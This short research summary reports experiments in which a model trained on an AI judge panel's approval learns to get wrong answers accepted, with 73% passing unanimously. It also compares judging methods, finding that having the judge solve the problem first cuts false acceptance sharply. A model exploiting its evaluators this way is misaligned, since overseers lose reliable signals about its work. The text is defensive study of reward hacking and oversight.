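Disagreement among judges is less useful for flagging wrong answers after a model has trained on the panel's approval. By the end of Zhou's experiment, the three judges unanimously accepted 73% of the wrong answers, so disagreement could have flagged at most 27% of them. Anyone who relies on a panel during training therefore needs people to check a random sample of the answers that every judge accepted.

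Changing how a judge works can help more than adding judges. Zhou told a 4-billion-parameter judge to recalculate each answer and reject it if in doubt, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was given, it accepted 1.2%. This judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. On programming problems, a weaker judge became slightly easier to fool when it had to commit to its own solution first.
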